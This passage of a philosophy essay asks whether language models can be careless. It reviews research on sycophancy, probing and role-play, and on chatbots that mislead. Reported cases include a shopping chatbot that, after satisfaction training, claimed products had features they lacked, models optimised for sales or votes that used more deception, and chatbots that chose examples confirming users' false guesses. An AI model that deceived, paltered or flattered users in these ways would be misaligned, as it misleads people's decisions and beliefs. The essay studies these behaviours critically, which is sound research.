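Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be morally responsible for what they write:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, which means acting in ways that express commitments one can justify or take back.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
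3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard their actions as their own.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something. When a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about the yard, and it means something to her. A thermometer showing 22°C seems to be about something only because people read it that way. If the yard is empty, the woman is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is just faulty. Keshet calls the woman's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived, and he thinks language models' writing has only the derived kind.

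Carelessness doesn't obviously require moral responsibility, since the chess player who left her queen where a pawn could take it was careless without wronging anyone. Keshet's reply to compatibilists matters more here. Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if everything they do has a cause, and many require only that actions respond to reasons. Keshet replies that language models fail this standard too, because they don't evaluate reasons or recognise them as reasons, and statistical correlations govern what they write. A model may try several solutions to a problem and choose the most frequent answer, but he denies that doing so means it understands them as competing reasons.

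This reply depends on the premise that a process based on statistical correlations can't also respond to reasons. Keshet supports it by noting that training teaches a network to predict human text and that sampling happens only when people use the finished model. That is true of pretraining, but in reinforcement learning the network writes its own answers during training, and its score can depend on whether they are correct. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, also warn against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a network trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. The same reasoning would imply that people never weigh reasons, because their neurons only pass on signals.

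The comparison with the thermometer is harder to answer. If reasons must mean something to the system itself, it isn't clear how any test of its behaviour could show that they do. But Millière and Buckner describe other accounts of the difference between a mistake and a fault, on which an internal state can be mistaken if its function is to carry certain information. A history of selection can give it that function. A frog's neural state might have the function of detecting flies because it helped frogs catch them, so it is mistaken when a bee sets it off. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training might give a network's states functions in the same way. Keshet could accept this and still say that grasping a reason takes more, but his case would then rest on the premise about intrinsic intentionality, not on how networks work.

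### Standing that people confer

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that models lack a position in a social practice, rather than a capacity. Fenoglio draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who compares conversation to a game in which people keep score of what others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to claim. Someone who makes a claim can be asked for her reasons, and others will trust her less if she has none. According to Fenoglio, a model's answers enter this game only as things for people to assess. People decide whether an answer is correct and are accountable for it, and the answer has no standing until they take it up. He thinks no behavioural evidence could change this, because it concerns the model's position in the practice. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

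Someone can have a capacity without the standing to act on it. A woman in the public gallery of a courtroom may notice that a witness has contradicted himself, even though she has no standing to object. The capacity reading concerns only whether a model can notice, so Fenoglio could be right about standing without affecting that question.

His view raises a different problem for the capacity reading. Carelessness is supposed to be a failure, and perhaps only something subject to a norm can fail. If norms apply only to participants in the practice, then a model that misses a bad objection it could have spotted hasn't failed at anything. Guide dogs cast some doubt on that condition. If a trained dog leads its owner into a lamp post because it is watching a squirrel, some people would call that careless, although nobody can ask the dog to justify itself.

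### The case for a low standard

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, takes nearly the opposite view. She is a functionalist, so she thinks that what makes something a belief or a desire is what it does, whether it occurs in a brain or a computer. She also thinks that weak reasons-responsiveness is enough, so an agent need only recognise and act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. (Full agency also requires other things, such as a stable identity over time.)

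Sekatskaya argues that current models already show some responsiveness to reasons. Developers want them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. For example, there is no exact rule for how frank to be about a friend's mediocre novel. To find a good compromise, a model has to track what the person wants and weigh it against the other aims. She suggests that a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could also respond to its own. Responding to other people's reasons is in any case the more relevant ability for Klenk's definition, which is about showing people their own reasons.

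But the argument works only if good compromises come from weighing reasons. A model may instead have learned from thousands of book reviews that people mention a strength before a weakness. A single success may also be luck, as with weak reactivity. The evidence would be better if the model became franker when the friend mentioned that he was about to pay a printer, but not when he only rephrased his request.

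In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues defend a more cautious position. They think it reasonable to ascribe beliefs, desires and knowledge to models that behave as if they had them, unless something counts against it, but they advise more caution about consciousness. They criticise two ways of debunking such ascriptions. One is to appeal to the causal history of a model's behaviour, as Keshet does. The other is to suggest that a model that solves a problem but fails on a slightly reworded version may never have had the ability.

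Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure may have another explanation. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive tokens, not letters. People have predictable lapses too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the story is about Noah, and we don't conclude from this mistake that they can't understand questions.

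This criticism allows that models may respond to reasons, but showing that they do would require the further premise that responding to reasons is as undemanding as Grzankowski and colleagues take belief to be. Many models also give way to users repeatedly, so anyone who says that models have this capacity has to explain why they so often fail to exercise it.

### Claims from users and from other sources

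When a model agrees with a user, it may keep a better answer and only be accommodating the user, like an employee who tells her boss that his plan is good while thinking it will fail. Or its answer may have changed, like that of a colleague who praises the plan because the boss has convinced him.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models are more like the colleague, at least on factual questions. They think a model revises its answers based on whatever information appears in the conversation, and gives the user's opinion too much weight. They tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. They added a sentence supporting a wrong answer and attributed it to the user, someone the user had asked, an expert, a reference work,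 several independent sources or a lookup tool.

All these sources led the models to adopt wrong answers, and the apparently credible ones did so far more often than the user. When the sentence included a source's accuracy rate (20, 50 or 90 per cent), the models followed sources with higher rates more often. If the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source. But the models followed an unsupported opinion more often when it was the user's own than when it came from a friend or a stranger.

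Adopting a wrong answer can be the right response to the evidence. Suppose a question has ten options and a model is 80 per cent sure of one, with the rest of its confidence spread evenly over the other nine. A source that is right 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, names a different answer. By Bayes' rule, the source's answer then has a probability of about 65 per cent and the model's original answer about 29 per cent, so the model should switch. If the source is right only half the time, the original answer remains more probable, at about 68 per cent against 17 per cent. Shapira and colleagues likewise judge a change by the support available at the time. But an unsupported "I believe" from a user usually gives much less reason to switch.

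Shapira and colleagues tested whether the models were only being agreeable by varying who would see their answers. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, and in both cases that the score depended only on correctness. The user's false belief had about the same effect either way. The researchers also checked that the models understood who would see the answer and could use this information in another task, so the models hadn't just ignored the instructions.

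This is good evidence against deliberate accommodation, since an employee flattering her boss would normally speak more freely once he can't hear her. It is weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing, since someone who has spent years agreeing with customers may keep doing so in an anonymous survey. Telling the models that only correctness counted may also have reduced any tendency to please in both versions.

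In another comparison, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus adopted it 27 per cent of the time and Sonnet 98 per cent. The models had first got half of the questions wrong, and on these the suggestion was correct. If we treat the rate for the source as H and the rate for the user as F, d′ is about 0.2 for Opus and 1.3 for Sonnet. So the model that seemed much less sycophantic also distinguished much less between a trustworthy source and a user's bare opinion. However, Opus may just have been surer of its answers, and Sonnet's d′ is imprecise because its rate for the source is so close to 100 per cent.

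Shapira and colleagues also looked for a common mechanism inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using only examples of models giving way to users, they chose 1,000 of the billions of values in each network and set them to zero. They expected this to reduce the behaviour without much affecting ordinary answers. The altered models gave way to users less often, even under kinds of pressure not used to choose the values, and still did about as well on general tests. But they also followed credible sources less often, including when a source would have corrected a mistake.

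The researchers then repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources, and about a third of the 1,000 values matched the first selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 per cent, so the two behaviours seem to share only part of their mechanism. This is stronger evidence than the overlapping neurons that Ma and colleagues found, because it comes from changing the network rather than only comparing its activity. It doesn't show that the shared part weighs reasons, since that part might just take in information, true or false, that both behaviours need.

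### What models write before they give way

If models privately kept the better answer, there might be signs of it in the reasoning that many now write before answering. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) examined this in five models that can process images, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The questions were about clocks, medical images, mathematical figures and photographs used to test for racial stereotypes. After a model answered correctly, the researchers asked again with a message supporting a wrong answer. Two of the five models, with a third to break ties, also judged whether the model had given in to the user in its reasoning and in its final answer. Their verdicts agreed well with those of human raters.

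Under pressure, a model's reasoning and its final answer nearly always switched to the user's answer together. The rates at which the two switched differed by an average of 1.4 percentage points when the pressure came with the question and 0.8 when it came in a later message. A model seldom reasoned to the right answer and then gave the user's. On the clock questions, the reasoning usually first went wrong in the description of the image, where the model described the hands in a different position.

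The models' responses to different kinds of pressure were only partly reasonable. When the pressure came with the question, claiming authority changed 45 per cent of answers on average, and stating a belief changed 30 per cent. This fits the finding that models give more weight to credible sources. But flatly asserting the wrong answer changed 58 per cent, although it gives a model less reason to change its answer than a claim to expertise does. Perhaps the models treated a flat assertion as part of the question.

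Corrupted reasoning might cause the wrong answer or only accompany it. Islam and colleagues tested this on cases in which a model had given way under all five kinds of pressure. They left the user's message in place but replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning the same model had written without pressure. They could do this with three of the models. The answers became correct again in 79.2 per cent of cases on the mathematical questions, but in only 31.4 per cent on the medical images.

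The mathematical result shows that the models' answers depend heavily on the text just before them. It doesn't show that the models followed the argument, because written reasoning usually ends by stating its conclusion, which the models may have copied. Inserting a bad derivation of the same conclusion would help tell these possibilities apart.

In most of the medical cases, the models reasoned correctly and then immediately gave an answer that still sided with the user. This looks like accommodation, but the models may have had no better-founded answer to keep. The questions were yes-or-no, and without pressure the five models answered only 53 to 66 per cent of them correctly, when guessing would give about 50, so many of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

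The audience test and the written reasoning suggest that models' answers usually change rather than just being hidden. This doesn't settle whether a capacity went unused. Marie, the engineer who misjudged the bridge, never reached the right conclusion, so she had none to hide. On Ayars's account, her capacity still went unused because she could have reached it.

### Reading an answer inside the network

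What a model writes may not accurately describe how it reached its answer, so researchers also study its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They often train a small program, called a probe, to read a particular piece of information from these numbers. Suppose the chatbot has apologised and now says that 17 × 24 is 407, but a probe can still read 408 from its activations. This result alone would not show that the chatbot knew the right answer all along.

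That conclusion would be premature, because the chatbot's first answer is still part of the conversation. The activations could encode 408 because the network has just processed that number. A researcher could check this by changing the first answer to 410. If the probe then reads 410, it is detecting the number in the earlier answer rather than the one the network treats as correct.

Even if the probe still reads 408, the information may play no part in what the model does. Millière and Buckner therefore require a second test, in which researchers alter the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly. When other researchers erased the information about whether a subject was singular or plural, the model got worse at choosing the matching verb. The chatbot needs a different version of this test, because 408 clearly didn't determine its answer. A researcher could strengthen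 the activity that the probe reads as 408. If the chatbot then kept the right answer despite the objection, it would be more plausible that the answer had been available and that something had overridden it.

Probes can also detect a different property from the intended one. Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 study in which Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a statement is true. After training on one set of statements, the probes did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. They may have detected something like how closely a sentence resembled a simple statement on Wikipedia.

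Reliably detecting 408 in the network would still show only that it had the answer to the sum. The capacity reading also depends on whether the model could recognise that the objection was bad. It would be more relevant to find a state that distinguishes sound from invalid objections, including new kinds, and affects the answer when no user is pressing for agreement.

### The model and the character it plays

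A chatbot asked to play Napoleon may write that it has never heard of aeroplanes, although the same model can explain how they fly. Some researchers think that chatbots are always playing a character, usually a helpful assistant. So if the assistant gives in to a bad objection, we can ask whether the assistant or the model should have recognized that the objection was bad.

In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung compare several versions of this idea. In one, which they base on a 2023 article by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, everything a chatbot writes is role-play, and any beliefs belong only to the character. In another, the network represents a character's beliefs and desires, and later training makes it favour the assistant over the many other characters it learned from human text. This version leaves open whether the model has mental states of its own. In a third, models play roles in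 some situations and act on their own beliefs and desires in others.

The distinction also affects what probes can show. Berger and Dung report a 2026 finding by Lampinen and colleagues that an internal state tracking whether claims are true changed with the character the model was playing. A probe might then show what the assistant takes to be true, or what the user's expert friend would say if the model were playing him, but not necessarily what the model itself believes, if it believes anything.

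Following the philosopher David Chalmers, Berger and Dung distinguish playing a character from realising it, which means actually having the character's mental states. If a model behaved like the assistant in every situation, it would be hard to say why it was only playing that character. They cite research by Lu and colleagues in which models stayed in the assistant's role when helping with code or writing, but tended to drift out of it in philosophical or emotional conversations. It is unclear how much a model can drift and still realise a character.

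Abilities are easier to attribute to the model than beliefs are. A character played by the model can lack abilities that the model has, as Napoleon does, but it can't reliably use an ability that the model lacks. Similarly, an actor can play a chess grandmaster on stage by following a script, but would need a grandmaster's skill to play like one in a real tournament. So if the assistant reliably spots bad objections, the model has whatever ability that takes. If the assistant misses one, the model may be unable to spot it or may be playing a character who doesn't.

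Testing the same objections in a new conversation doesn't fully settle whether the ability was available to the assistant, because a model grading arguments may be playing the role of a strict examiner instead. To find out, researchers would have to keep the original instructions and add at most a reminder.

Berger and Dung point out that role-play can be less dangerous than real deception when the person deceived is fictional too. A model playing a secret agent may lie to "Mr President", but the user knows it is a story. The woman who asks a health assistant about her diet isn't part of a story. If an actor dressed as a medieval guard knows the town well but gives a lost tourist wrong directions because his character wouldn't know the way, we can call the actor careless.

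For the capacity reading, it usually makes little difference whether we mean the model or the assistant, as long as the ability was available in that conversation. If only retraining could have made the model use it while playing the assistant, there was no fair opportunity to use it. The functional reading doesn't depend on the distinction, since it concerns only why the system used that means of influence. The concern reading depends on it much more, because an assistant that cares too little about the user's reasons is evidence of carelessness only if the model realises the character rather than just describing it, as a novel might describe a selfish man.

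## Whether models use reasons when they try to influence people

Most of the experiments so far tested what a model does when someone tries to change its answer. Careless influence concerns what a model does when it tries to change someone else's mind, which takes a different capacity. A salesman may give way only to his customers' good objections, yet choose every word of his own pitch because it sells. Similarly, a model that never gave in to a bad objection could still be careless towards its users.

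### Klenk's test

Klenk proposed, as an "initial idea", comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons. This comparison is easier to make with language models than with people, because researchers can ask a model to write the alternative but can usually only guess at what a person would have written.

Suppose a swimming pool charges £8 for a single swim and £40 for a monthly subscription, and its chatbot is instructed to sell subscriptions. A user mentions that she swims about twice a month. The chatbot replies that members swim more and feel better for it, and that the pool will waive the joining fee until midnight. A researcher then gives the same model the same facts in a new conversation and asks it to help the user decide. This time it writes that two swims cost £16 and that a subscription would save her money only if she went more than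 five times a month.

The second message gives the user a reason that the first left out, and Klenk would take the difference as a sign of indifference. But a single comparison can mislead. Models rarely write the same message twice, so some differences mean nothing. Matching messages can mislead too. If the user swam ten times a month, the chatbot might include the same sum in its sales message because it would help to sell the subscription. The two messages would then match, as they would for Gorin's politician. To detect this, researchers could request both messages for many users who differ only in how often they swim. If the sum appears in the sales messages only when it favours the subscription, the prospect of a sale explains it better than an aim to show users their reasons.

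On the functional reading, the second message matters only as evidence about the first. If the chatbot mentioned the midnight deadline because deadlines sell, its influence was careless, even if the model could never have worked out what two swims cost. The capacity reading also requires that, when the model wrote the first message, it could reliably have produced messages like the second and the pool's instructions allowed them. An instruction to sell subscriptions allows the model to mention the price of two swims, but an instruction never to mention single tickets does not. A model that obeys the second instruction is more like an announcer reading out somebody else's advert.

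If a model writes a better message after a new instruction, it probably has the general ability to write one. This is weaker evidence that it neglected anything the first time, because it did what it was told both times. The clearest case of an unused capacity would be a model that had already been told to help the user and could identify the reason that mattered to her, but left it out.

### Claims that come apart from beliefs

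Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, describe something close to this case. They wanted to measure indifference to truth in Frankfurt's sense, so they compared what a model tells users with what it seems to believe. To measure belief, they put the matter to the model as a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability, p, that it gave to a statement's being true. The claim, y, is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

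BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the two in the middle, r is 0 and the index is 1. A model that asserted only the two statements it thought false would score 0.01 again, because a consistent liar has to pay attention to the truth.

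In the main experiment, a shop's chatbot helped customers choose between three products. The customer could see only the prices and asked about a particular feature. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's information listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or had no entry for the feature. They tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

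| Chatbot's information about the feature | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| No entry | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks it | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The training also raised the Bullshit Index by 0.285. In one example, a customer needed a television with an OLED screen. Before training, Llama-2-7b said that two of the three televisions had no panel type listed and the third wasn't OLED, and offered to look for others. After training, it suggested that the first two could offer "superior picture quality with deeper blacks".

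A change in instructions can't explain this, because the chatbot's task was to help customers decide both before and after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. The formulas for sensitivity and bias partly support this. If H is how often Llama-3-8b claimed a feature that the product had, and F is how often it claimed one that the product lacked, then d′ fell from 2.3 to 1.5 and c fell from about 0 to −1.2. The trained model still distinguished the two cases fairly well in what it told customers, but it had become much more inclined to say yes.

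This is good evidence of a capacity that the model had and didn't use. The chatbot had the information, and the customer had said which feature she needed, so the missing feature was plainly a reason for her not to buy. The main doubt is about the measure of belief, because an answer to a multiple-choice question is also an output. It shows that the model had a general ability to report the fact when asked that way, but perhaps the model couldn't use that ability as easily while talking to a customer. The models are also small and now old, and the study shows what training for immediate satisfaction can do, but today's developers may not train models that way.

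Other results in the same study depend more on instructions. In one scenario, GPT-4o-mini played a salesperson selling a used car whose engine misfired. It mentioned the misfires but added that they might be easy to fix for someone handy with cars. When the researchers told models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, several made considerably more claims without evidence. These models may have been able to give better advice, but the conflict of interest in the prompt changed their messages.

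Asking the models to reason before they answered increased empty rhetoric and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. So models don't necessarily use reasoning to find what the user needs to know. These results are less certain than those in the table because another language model classified the answers, and people who classified a sample of them often disagreed with one another.

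El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. Deception increased even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. On the functional reading, this is strong evidence of carelessness, because the optimisation favoured whatever won over the audience. To call it carelessness on the capacity reading, we would also need to know whether the models could tell which of their statements were deceptive.

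### Models with instructions to persuade

We learn less about unused capacities from the largest experiments on how models influence people, because the researchers told every model to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each model tried to win people over to a given position using one of eight strategies.

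Presenting facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Listening to people's views before arguing with them worked worse than that basic instruction. Giving models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point on average, although showing a person the reasons she has would require knowing something about her.

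The researchers also trained a program to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the model wrote at least 12 replies, and the one with the highest predicted effect was sent. This added 2.3 points for the open models. It also led them to make more factual claims, some of which may have shown people good reasons. But on the functional reading, the replies were still careless, because the program would have picked flattery if flattery had scored higher.

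Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation with that instruction and fewer than 10 without it. By a rough calculation, it gave people about twice as many accurate claims and four times as many inaccurate ones. It may have run out of facts it knew well, so the result doesn't show that it could have made 25 claims as accurately as it made 10.

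The inaccuracy may have been only a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it didn't become more persuasive. So its persuasiveness didn't seem to depend much on whether its claims were true or false, which roughly fits Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech made without concern for the truth.

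In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against people with strong incentives to do well. Across 18,978 conversations, the models were more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, some of them world champions. In the first study, they beat the debaters by 4.6 points. In another study, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and a conversation with Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a professional canvasser.

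The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also hardly noticed inaccuracies. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

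It is hard to say how far such conversations reveal reasons, because that depends on why they work. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why more claims persuade people more. Each claim may add a little to the overall effect, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Accurate and relevant claims could reveal reasons under the first two explanations, but under the third, people are responding to the number of claims rather than their content.

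When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither had much lasting effect, but the models' effect did not fade proportionally faster than the humans'. One might expect it to if the models had merely overwhelmed people, so there is no sign that they persuaded people more superficially than humans did.

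Neither set of experiments includes the second half of Klenk's test, because nobody asked the models to help the same people decide. The models in the 2026 study used facts because the researchers told them to, and the researchers chose that strategy because it had worked best before. This makes the influence careless on the functional reading, even where the facts were true. On the capacity reading, it shows only that models follow instructions. Some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones, but this could reflect differences in ability as easily as differences in how well the models used their ability.

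*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) comes closer to providing the missing comparison. When researchers told models to promote conspiracy theories, people came to believe the theories more. Telling the models to use only accurate and truthful information made them much less persuasive, largely because they often argued against the theory they were supposed to promote. The added instruction didn't say which claims were false, so the models must have been able to recognise that for themselves. They could therefore write an honest message, at least when reminded to. But it would be odd to say they overlooked the truth in the original conversations, where they were following an instruction to mislead.

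### True examples that mislead

A chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false. In a classic psychological task, people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to guess the rule behind them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) used a version in which the rule was that all three numbers are even. People often guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. If a chatbot then shows them 8-10-12, the example fits both the true rule and their guess.

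A user who applies Bayes' rule correctly can still become almost certain of something false if she doesn't know how the chatbot picks its examples. Suppose she thinks that the narrow rule and the true one are equally likely, and that 10 sequences fit the narrow rule while 1,000 fit the true one, including those 10. If the chatbot picks at random from the sequences that fit whichever rule is correct, 8-10-12 is 100 times as likely under the narrow rule, so seeing it should make her 99 per cent sure that the narrow rule is correct. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it fits her guess, she was just as likely to see it under either rule, and she should stay at 50 per cent.

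Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. Let d₀ be what users have already seen, and let d₁ be a new example that the chatbot generates from a user's own guess. If users guess each rule h in proportion to how probable they think it is, then averaged over their guesses and the examples they receive,

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

On average, then, users give each rule the same probability after the example as before it. The group gets no closer to the truth, but individual users become surer of whatever they guessed.

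In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds of the game with GPT-5.1-Chat. They stated a guess in each round and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule (%) | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed to confirm the user's guess | 8.4 | +9.5 |
| No instruction about which examples to choose | 5.9 | +5.4 |
| Instructed to contradict the user's guess | 14.1 | −20.6 |
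| Random examples from a prepared list | 29.5 | −56.8 |

The chatbot's task was to run a game in which people try to discover a rule. When it had no instructions about which examples to choose, it had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses, so following an instruction to confirm can't explain what it did. Someone who wanted to help the players would have shown them an example that didn't fit their guess.

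The third row shows that the same model could produce such examples. The difference in how many people found the rule was barely significant, but the difference in confidence was large. The random examples helped people even more, but they came from a list the researchers had prepared, so they don't show what the model could have done.

This suggests an unused capacity, though less clearly than the shopping experiment does. An instruction to contradict the user's guess is more than a reminder, since it tells the model which kind of example to use. A trainee teacher might produce a counterexample on request without realising that her pupil needs one. The model may also have taken each guess as a request for a matching example, in which case it misunderstood the user rather than disregarded her reasons. A fairer test would remind the model only that the user is trying to find the true rule,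 and check whether it then chooses examples that could disprove her guess.
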